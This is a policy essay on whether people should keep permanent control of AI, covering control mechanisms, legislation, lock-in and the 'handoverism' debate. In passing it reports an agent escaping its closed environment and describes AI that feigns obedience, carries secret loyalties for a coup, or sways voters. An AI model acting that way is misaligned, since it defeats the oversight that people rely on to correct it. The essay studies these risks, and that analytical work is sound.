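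A small difference in growth produces a large difference in size if it lasts. Suppose two societies start out the same size. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends a little more on music and holidays and grows by 2.7 per cent. After 1,000 years the first is about 18 times as large as the second. A tax that slowed the first society to 2.7 per cent would keep them level, but an untaxed third society would then outgrow both, so the tax works only if every competitor has to pay it.

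Bostrom concludes that only global coordination can stop this process in the long run. He calls a world with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" a singleton. A world government would be one example, but *What is a Singleton?* describes a much broader idea and notes that a singleton need not be rigid, inefficient or meddlesome like a large bureaucracy. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. A democratic federation could do this, as could a dictator, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone shared and reliably enforced.

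So the argument supports having some authority, but not specifically a human one. A machine that collected the tax would solve the problem as well as a parliament would. The authority might also be a conqueror. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first state with superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme and keep its lead permanently. That would end the competition, but most people would have no say in what replaced it. The doctrine also assumes that the winning state could control its own superintelligence.

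Bostrom's argument comes closer to showing that the authority must be permanent. Competition would return if the authority dissolved, so some authority may have to last as long as there is anything to compete over. But an authority can last while its rules and rulers change, as the British Parliament has lasted for centuries while the electorate grew from a small minority of men to nearly every adult. People could coordinate for fifty years and then give the job to somebody or something else. The conclusion that people must always keep the job requires the further premise that no machine could ever be fit for it. The motive premise gives a reason to distrust the machines companies build now, but a much weaker reason to distrust every machine anyone could ever build.

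### Four things called control

People who call for human control of AI may be asking for any of four things.

| Kind of control | Who holds it | How it could fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal right to oversee | Regulators, courts, and the staff or auditors whom the law appoints | Overseers lack the time, knowledge or courage to use it, or the developer moves abroad | Inspect records, question staff, plant errors and see who notices |
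| A practical ability to stop a system | Whoever runs the computers | The system has copies elsewhere, or too much depends on it | Switch it off in unannounced drills |
| A trained disposition to obey | The developer creates it, and it benefits whomever the system accepts as its overseer | The system only pretends, or obeys the wrong person | Test its behaviour and look inside it, neither of which is reliable yet |
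| A limit on capability | Governments and chip makers, or developers who agree to hold back | Someone trains a system in secret, or better software makes the limit obsolete | Count chips, measure computing, test models |

Any one of these can exist without the others. A regulator may have the right to halt a system but not know where its copies are. Someone who steals a model can switch it on and off without having the right to do so. Making AI obedient and limiting its capability are ways to preserve the practical ability to control it as it improves.

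### The right to look and the right to say no

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act creates a legal right to oversee certain "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or help run power grids. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse a result, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

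It is easier for an inspector to check that the stop button works than to tell whether the person beside it contributes anything. Someone who has to approve 500 CV rankings a day, with less than a minute for each, will probably approve nearly all of them. The EU AI Act also classifies these systems by their use, not their intelligence. That makes sense for a program that sorts CVs, but Article 14, which requires human oversight, was not written for a machine that could outwit its overseer.

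In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord is not specifically about machines that surpass people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the agreement morally binding (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*).

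The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, announce a timetable for technical safety controls, and hire an external auditor, though the auditor has no deadline for completing any work. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

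Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve, but they will learn little from this about what the auditor will see. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace one that asks awkward questions, a problem familiar from financial accounting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until it does, a company can legally break its promise and drop out.

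*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would go considerably further. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new leading model when they begin to train it or use it internally, not only before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

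Inspection gives control only if it comes with the power to block, and using that power requires somebody to decide which risks are unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. He still supports the power to block, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own plans.

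### Who holds the switch?

At present, the practical ability to stop an AI system belongs mostly to the company that runs it. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its closed environment. OpenAI was therefore able to stop at least the systems it still ran, but a company that loses money whenever it pauses has a reason to pause late.

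In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes building part of the off switch into AI chips, using security features similar to those that let a phone's owner lock it after a theft. A chip could, for example, stop working unless it regularly received a new permission that only an authorised body could issue. Such a chip would stop if people did nothing, whereas an ordinary off switch works only if they notice a problem and reach the machine in time.

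Under this design, whoever issues the permissions can turn off much of the world's computing. A government could use that power against a rival or its own critics, and a thief who copied the secret key could keep a forbidden system running. The design also does not restrict chips without the feature, including the millions already in use.

### Obedience by training

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its AI models to behave. It puts what the company calls broad safety above every other priority, including ethics. This means Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, even when it is confident that it is right. Anthropic wants this corrigibility by commitment because imperfect training might leave a model with bad values it doesn't know it has.

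Under the constitution, Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape. This gives people less than full control, since they can stop such a machine but can't make it do everything they want. The limit is deliberate, because a machine that obeyed every order would be very useful to a tyrant.

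A model that is loyal to its overseers has to know who they are. Anthropic's constitution gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say on safety, and says Claude should stop helping if someone steals it or if people inside the company bypass those processes. So human control here mainly means control by one company, for now, subject to the law. Anthropic also ties the priority on safety to the present period of AI development and expects to allow its models more independence as trust grows. The constitution is probably the most explicit attempt so far to train a machine to accept human control, but it is a poor example of locking that control in.

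People can read Anthropic's constitution to learn what it wants Claude to be like, but they need better tests and interpretability tools to find out whether the training worked.

### Ceilings

A limit on capability avoids the problem of controlling a superintelligence by preventing anyone from building one. Aguirre's "gates" would close off systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Tools with only one or two of these properties could still be extremely capable. Governments would require companies to report how much computing they use, and would set hard caps on the computing used to train and run a system. The cap on running a system would limit how fast it can think, and the machine's speed was the main problem for Aguirre's slow chief executive. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm those systems did, even without negligence,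 while makers of more limited tools would have some protection from this liability.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Computing is also much easier to measure than intelligence. But it is only a stand-in for intelligence, and the relationship between them keeps changing. If software efficiency doubled every year, a fixed cap would soon permit systems far more capable than those it was meant to prevent, so the authority would have to halve the cap every year to maintain the same limit on capability.

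Several other proposals call for a ceiling without specifying how it would work. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and Hinton signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and Congress has not passed, would put a ban into American law. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

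Reason's headline identifies a real difficulty. A ban that applies only to superintelligence may come too late, because the system will already exist by the time inspectors recognise it. Banning its precursors could avoid this problem, but would almost certainly also ban some systems that people already use and like. An American ban would also leave foreign developers unrestricted.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, ask all leading developers to accept "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want these limits because they agree with Aguirre that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also want proof of sufficient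 safeguards before developers pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words (or parts of words) that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*]

A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 one time and 1/8 the next has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

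Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't saturate the way exam scores do, but it works poorly as a limit "relative to people". In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and three colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small models of the time. AI passed people years ago by this measure, so we can use it to rank models but not to tell how far any of them is ahead of us. Reinforcement learning and better tools can also make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, and a developer could stay under a limit by deliberately making a model slightly worse at predicting text.

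As Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI similarly wanted people around the world to set the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the new proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is slightly unfair, since a limit can change and still be binding, as speed limits are, but speed limits are also specified and enforced.

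### Slowing down

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow it down instead. Under his proposed law, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

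The AI Futures Project modelled how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians from wide distributions, and the project assumed that companies apply the waiting periods to all the relevant models from now on.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
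| 60-to-90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay, by contrast, postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The main reason for the difference is probably that Anthropic's research, which is most of the work that improves the next model, continues during the delay. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period slows the feedback from each new model to its successor.

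Anthropic wants to use the six-week delay to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that work could be valuable even if the danger arrived on almost the same day. But a delay gives nobody authority over what happens afterwards. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. This is the coordination problem Bostrom described, but with two countries and a much shorter timetable.

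### How could a rule last a million years?

None of these proposals would lock in human control. A later Congress could repeal the Sanders–Casar ban, companies can leave the accord, and OpenAI's limits are meant to change. Even Aguirre would allow humanity as a whole to open the gates later, once it knew how to do so safely. Strict lock-in would need an arrangement that survived changes in government, opinion and eventually civilisation.

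Past institutions give little reason to think this is possible. Political scientists who studied national constitutions since 1789 found that they lasted about 19 years on average. Founders die, their successors reinterpret the rules or stop believing in them, subjects rebel, and foreign armies invade. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* described its own claim that AI could make societies stable for billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy", supported by some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel but no in-depth technical report.

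In 2022 Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman supplied such a report, *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that AI able to do everything people can do would remove most of the usual causes of change:

- **Memory.** A digital system can store a detailed account of its founders' values and copy it without error. It can also keep the AI systems that understood those values best, and start them up again centuries later to ask what a rule meant.
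- **Loyalty.** Officials and soldiers grow old and change their minds. An institution could staff itself with AI systems that share its goals, compare them regularly with stored originals, and replace any that had drifted.
- **Defence.** AI police and soldiers would not join a rebellion. If the institution had the support of most of the world's economic and military power when it began, no outsider would be strong enough to overthrow it.

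Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Keeping several copies of a rulebook can make it last far longer. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others, and that the institution restores all the copies each year to match the majority. A single copy lasts 100 years on average. With three copies, the majority stays correct for about 3,400 years on average, and with eleven, for about 2.3 billion. A monastery could protect manuscripts this way, but officials could be copied and restored only if they were AIs.

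The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a single flaw had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the rulebook would last about 10,000 years on average, however many copies there were. AI systems that share a design could easily share a flaw, such as a mistaken view of what the founders meant. The scheme also assumes that people have learned to give AI exactly the goals they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be feasible under that assumption, not that it would be wise.

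Even a perfectly remembered rule can be unclear in cases nobody imagined. If the rule is that humans must have final authority over AI, someone would eventually have to decide whether "humans" includes people who have replaced parts of their brains with computers or copied their minds onto computers. The founders' text might not answer that question. An archived AI could, but then an AI would be deciding who counts as human, and therefore who has authority over AI.

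### AI as the guardian of human control

This difficulty is part of a larger one. *AGI and Lock-In* describes using AI to preserve the rules, interpret them and defeat anyone who resists. If the rule is that people have the last word over AI, lasting human control would depend on AI systems that nobody could overrule.

Suppose that in 300 years a large majority of people votes to hand authority to machines. If the system that enforces human control obeys them, human control was never locked in. If it refuses, a machine has overruled humanity on perhaps the most important question people could ever decide. People might still direct every other AI system, but they would have lost control of the one that mattered most.

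Constitutions raise a similar but milder problem. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity, whatever the size of the majority. But the judges who enforce this ban are human and serve no more than twelve years each, and their successors can read the clause differently. An AI court with perfect memory would make the arrangement last by removing that flexibility.

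People could lock in a procedure for changing their minds instead of a fixed result. For example, the enforcing system might permit a handover only after two referendums held twenty years apart. That would prevent people from handing over control in a brief panic, but later generations could still undo the arrangement, so human control would not be fully locked in. The system would still have to judge whether the votes were genuine, which could be difficult if other AI systems had spent the twenty years persuading the voters.

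A ceiling on AI capability would make a powerful guardian less necessary. If nobody built AI much more intelligent than people, human inspectors with fairly ordinary software could count the chips and visit the data centres. But they would have to succeed every year. If they had only a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of missing a secret project that succeeded, the ceiling would still have about an even chance of failing within 700 years. A guardian intelligent enough to bring that risk close to zero might itself exceed the ceiling.

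## Should people keep the last word permanently, even if machines decide better?

Even if people could keep authority over AI for as long as they liked, they would have to decide how long to keep it. Nobody can yet tell whether a powerful machine has good goals, so people have a strong reason to stay in charge now. But people in 2126 might have a machine that they had good reason to trust and that ran courts, hospitals and peace talks much better than they could. If they still kept the last word, some people would die whom the machine would have saved.

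In the autumn of 2026 this became a public quarrel among essayists and AI executives, who call support for handover "handoverism".

### The case for handing over

Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read in the AI industry, defended handover that October in an essay called *Against Against Handover*. He argues that government is a service, and that people could automate it if AI governed better than politicians do, just as they automate other services once machines do them better.

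Parekh (2026), in *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, reports that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism. Handoverism puts human interests first but holds that aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best, which Alexander finds plausible. Successionism holds that AI should succeed people as rulers of the Earth, even if it tramples on human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Critics sometimes take handoverism to mean that AI should replace humanity.

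He describes five versions of handover, and their names suggest a wide range: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemal Atatürk founded Turkey as a secular republic, and for decades its army removed elected governments that it thought were betraying his principles. A president normally serves a fixed term under laws that other people write, and a parliament has many members who can outvote one another. Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI system with only those powers would leave people to settle nearly everything among themselves.

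In the "God" version, people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thinks this is the version Alexander prefers. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of what a handover would involve.

The comparison with services supports some of these versions better than others. People who hire an accountant can fire her and usually find another, and they decide what the accounts are for. An AI president whom voters could remove would be a service in this sense, but nobody could dismiss a godlike AI that had arranged the world as it saw fit. Alexander could answer that nobody would need to dismiss a fully aligned AI. That may be true, but the argument then depends on trusting that particular AI, and the comparison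 with services no longer supports it.

Supporters of handing control to AI also point to self-driving cars, according to the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). They argue that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, they argue, refusing to hand over control might be irrational or even unethical.

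With cars, though, it is unusually easy to find out whether a machine does better than people, because cars make millions of trips and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. Governing is harder to test, because there is only one world to govern and people disagree about what counts as governing it well. We could measure whether a machine was better at reducing deaths from malaria, but it is much harder to see how we could measure whether it was better at deciding how much freedom to give up for safety.

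Many people who expect a handover don't want one. Teslo, a scientist and writer, quotes an employee of a big AI company who said that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome". The employee saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and still thought AI rule much better than everyone dying. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who writes as roon says that organisations that bet on AI have done so well that they end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals. This is the selection premise again, used to argue that handover will happen whether or not anyone thinks it is a good idea.

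Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies supports some version of handover, and that the share is higher among core staff at the companies. Her figures are impressions from conversations, not survey results, and they probably include people who are resigned to handover as well as people who welcome it.

### Is it inevitable?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, has criticised resignation to AI control more than AI control itself. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he said the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of companies and governments. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that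 the views were his own.

His main evidence is the labour market. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to a believer in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, the believer would have predicted far more unemployment than there is now. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also reports his main doubt, which is that people may have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat human competitors.

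Ball is right that people have kept their jobs longer than many forecasters of AI progress would have guessed. This is good evidence about how fast AI displaces workers, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new technology spreads slowly through an economy, but it is weaker evidence about how many jobs people will eventually keep. Horses kept most of their jobs for decades after the first steam locomotives, partly because railways needed horse-drawn carts to carry goods to and from the stations. The situation Ball worries about, in which AI no longer needs human partners, has hardly begun.

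### Self-determination, consent and trust

Handing control to machines might be a good idea even if it is avoidable. Critics give at least three reasons against it, often all at once. Suppose that researchers have proved beyond doubt that a machine is benevolent, and that every adult alive has voted to put it in charge. This would answer some of the objections, since nobody could complain that the machine might be lying or that a company had imposed it on them. Anyone who still objects must think that people lose something by not governing themselves, however well the machine governs them.

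Teslo and Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the blog Tracing Woodgrains, both think people should keep the last word permanently, even if machines decide better. Teslo writes that after a handover people would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide their civilisation's direction, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) says that the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves, not one that claims to solve all their problems for them.

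The strength of this objection depends on why self-government matters. Some people value it because they know their own interests better than any ruler does. That reason disappears if the machine knows their interests better still. Others value it for its own sake, just as many adults would refuse to let their parents choose their spouse even if the parents had excellent judgement. Better machines don't weaken this second reason, but people still have to weigh self-government against everything else they care about. Someone whose child is dying of a disease that the machine could cure may care more about the cure than about collective self-government.

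A defender of handover can also say that most people have very little self-determination to lose. One voter in an electorate of 150 million almost never changes a result, and nobody voted on whether to have the industrial revolution. An aligned AI might leave people freer in their own lives than their present governments do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks humanity now steers itself wisely, but it doesn't quite answer Zhou, who wants people to go on arguing and competing over the future even if nobody wins.

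If people strongly want to govern themselves, an AI system that was really aligned with them would take this into account and might refuse to govern them. Zhou half hopes for this, and imagines the machine remembering what people wrote and handing the pen "right back". But people would then govern themselves only because the machine let them. On some accounts of domination that Bales describes, they would still be dominated, like the subjects of a king who happens never to interfere.

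Consent is a separate issue because it concerns who makes the decision. Teslo asks where most of humanity's consent comes in, and Zhou writes, "I do not consent." When Alexander says that people should determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, it matters a great deal whom "our" includes. If one company's staff satisfied themselves and went ahead, eight billion other people would have a complaint even if the machine turned out to be wonderful. A patient would have a similar complaint against a surgeon who operated successfully without asking.

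A worldwide vote could answer this complaint for most people now alive, but not for those who voted against or for people born later. Later generations don't consent to a constitution either, but they can normally amend it, while a handover to a machine that nobody can remove would bind them permanently. Permanent human control has the same defect. If people in 2300 overwhelmingly wanted a trustworthy machine to govern them and a rule from 2030 prevented it, they could fairly object that they had never consented to the rule.

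The remaining objection, which Teslo mentions, is that people couldn't tell whether the machine was benevolent. Current tests and tools for looking inside AI systems are not nearly good enough to settle that. But this objection supports keeping human control only until the tests are good enough.

Zhou makes the more ambitious claim that perfect alignment is impossible because every person and every group is a coalition of wills struggling for control, so there is no single will for a machine to align with. He therefore rejects "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that a machine could work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then do it.

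A standard puzzle about voting shows how he could be right about groups. Suppose humanity divides into three equal parts, which rank three futures differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of people | exploration | art | comfort |
| Another third | art | comfort | exploration |
| The remaining third | comfort | exploration | art |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer exploration to art, two thirds prefer art to comfort, and two thirds prefer comfort to exploration. Whichever the machine chooses, two thirds of people would have preferred the same alternative. More thought might change people's rankings and end this cycle, but that isn't guaranteed.

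The puzzle shows that "what humanity wants" may have no exact answer, but not that a machine would govern badly, since parliaments face the same problem and still manage to govern. Zhou would reply that people who lose a vote today can try again in a few years, whereas "a permanent peace means permanent losers". This is a strong argument against any permanent ruler, whether machine or human. Zhou accepts this, because he thinks no good comes of anyone taking absolute power.

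### "Not a plan"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, opposes handover but thinks most of its other opponents haven't faced the problem. He writes in *AI #197* (2026) that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or would soon collapse.

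The instability comes from competition, which rewards whoever delegates most to superintelligent systems. Somebody would have to stop everyone from delegating too much, and would probably need a superintelligent system to do it. People would then depend on that system, which would come close to handing it control.

Mowshowitz discusses Boaz Barak's idea of using aligned AI systems to keep misaligned ones in check. Barak says that the present path won't achieve this and that it would take a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type, but also a perfect illustration of having no plan.

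Mowshowitz's challenge is fair, and it is most serious for people who want both superintelligence soon and permanent human control. It is less serious for those who would accept limits on how far AI may surpass people, as OpenAI has proposed, because the systems might stay within a range that people could supervise. His own exception, a decision not to build superintelligence, has the same problem, since it also has to survive competition and somebody has to enforce it year after year. But it has a large advantage because the enforcers would face human cheats rather than superhuman ones.

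AI companies are already delegating some of their work to AI. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research has warned about "handoff" at these companies and wants them to tell governments how much of the relevant work they have automated. This would at least let people see how much they were delegating before it became hard to take back.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also described a slide, several years old and revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

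The article linked this outlook to Dario Amodei, citing his public remarks. He told the New York Times in February that people will want to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. He also argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies use them first. In 2024 he imagined AI systems directing human researchers as professors direct graduate students, and described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But Mills also reported his view that people will often want to "stay in charge", even when AI would decide better. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often publicly supported human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

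Amodei wrote in reply the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. According to Castro's Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he said the article had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Castro notes that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight, while *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

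Most of the remarks Mills quoted concern tasks, though some of those tasks are alarming. A driverless car makes life-or-death decisions without governing anybody. The sketch of the economy is different, because deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. Amodei offered it as one possibility among others and said the distribution could derive from human values, so it doesn't show that he favours handover. But the sketch makes his distinction between performing tasks and governing less clear than he suggests. An AI system that assesses disability benefit claims is completing a task while also exercising government power over the people whose claims it decides.

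Many small delegations to machines could add up to a large one. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in 5, 10 or 20 years people will "just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Parliaments might still vote, but control would have passed to machines without anyone deciding that it should, and it would be hard to say when.

Amodei's denial shows only what he says he believes, and the report about his employees may be accurate even if he disagrees with them. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, went through full corporate approval. He also reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus.

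Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh, for example, lists Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who expect a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. But Brown may expect a handoff without favouring it, and a colleague's opinion is weak evidence of Amodei's.

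Executives at other companies had already begun to argue publicly for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

These remarks also come from competitors. Anthropic went public the week before the Axios article, and Ball, who popularised the phrase "silent consensus", works for its main rival. Mowshowitz thinks that "top AI executives" in the article is largely code for a claim that OpenAI likes to spread. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for praising human control without substantially changing what they were building, but he has commercial and political incentives too. Williams describes handover as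 extremely unpopular with the public, and politicians have noticed. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". AI executives therefore have reason to deny favouring handover, whatever they privately believe.

Companies' actions are better evidence than their leaders' statements about free will. The companies all sell systems that take over more and more human decisions, and say that people should keep the final ones. Castro suspects that the executives differ less in practice than they do in their rhetoric.

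### Which humans?

A dictator's control of AI would also be human control, though nobody in this dispute has asked for that. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government and failed, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems doing the work of soldiers and officials might not refuse such orders.

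Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army later buys. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties and making sure that no small group has exclusive access to the best ones. Training machines to refuse is in tension with human control, because a machine that refuses a usurper's orders will sometimes disobey the person using it. Designers can reduce the conflict by making the machine answer to a legal process instead of a person. But in a coup, people disagree about who represents the law, and the machine would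 have to take a side or do nothing.

People who intend to use their power well may also be dangerous. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises another of Alexander's ideas. Alexander wants to leave room for a plan in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin thinks this plan sounds very different from an openly domineering plan for America to build such AI first, but that the two are basically the same, since in both "we are the good guys" and therefore must have the power before anyone else does.

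He probably overstates the similarity, because a company that used its lead to make AI safer would leave the world better off than one that used it to dominate others. But his point is stronger from an outsider's perspective, since most people can't check the intentions of a company's leaders any better than they can check an AI system's goals. Leaders can also change their minds or lose their jobs. If the difficulty of verifying good intentions is a reason not to trust a machine with permanent power, it is also a reason not to trust a board of directors with it.

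Dictators die, but AI could preserve a dictator's instructions and keep enforcing them indefinitely after his death. People who want to lock in human control therefore have to make sure first that control is widely shared. If they lock it in before sharing it, somebody may seize it in the meantime.

### Freezing a mistake

Even a democratic arrangement could preserve bad values. In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world, and few people in power saw much wrong with it. If the governments of the time had been able to make their laws permanent, they would probably have made slavery permanent. People in 2026 have probably made mistakes of comparable size, and they can't be sure which of their beliefs are mistaken.

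Locking in human control is less drastic than locking in a set of laws, because later generations could still change everything else. They could abolish meat or money, for example. But it does fix the moral opinion that human authority should come before every other consideration, including how well anyone governs, and a later generation that disagreed could not reverse it.

Joe Carlsmith examines the fear behind this in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a 2024 essay series. Like Grace, he points out that people's values also differ from one another's. If value is so fragile that small differences are fatal, nearly everyone has reason to fear nearly everyone else, as well as machines. He adds that human values might drift much further apart if each person could reflect for a thousand years and then reshape the world.

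The argument removes an easy reason for permanent human control, the idea that human values are safe simply because they are human. Anyone who relies on that idea has to say which humans' values they mean. But the argument doesn't show that machines are as safe as people. Humans have similar bodies and childhoods and share a long evolutionary history, so two strangers probably have more in common with each other than either has with an AI system.

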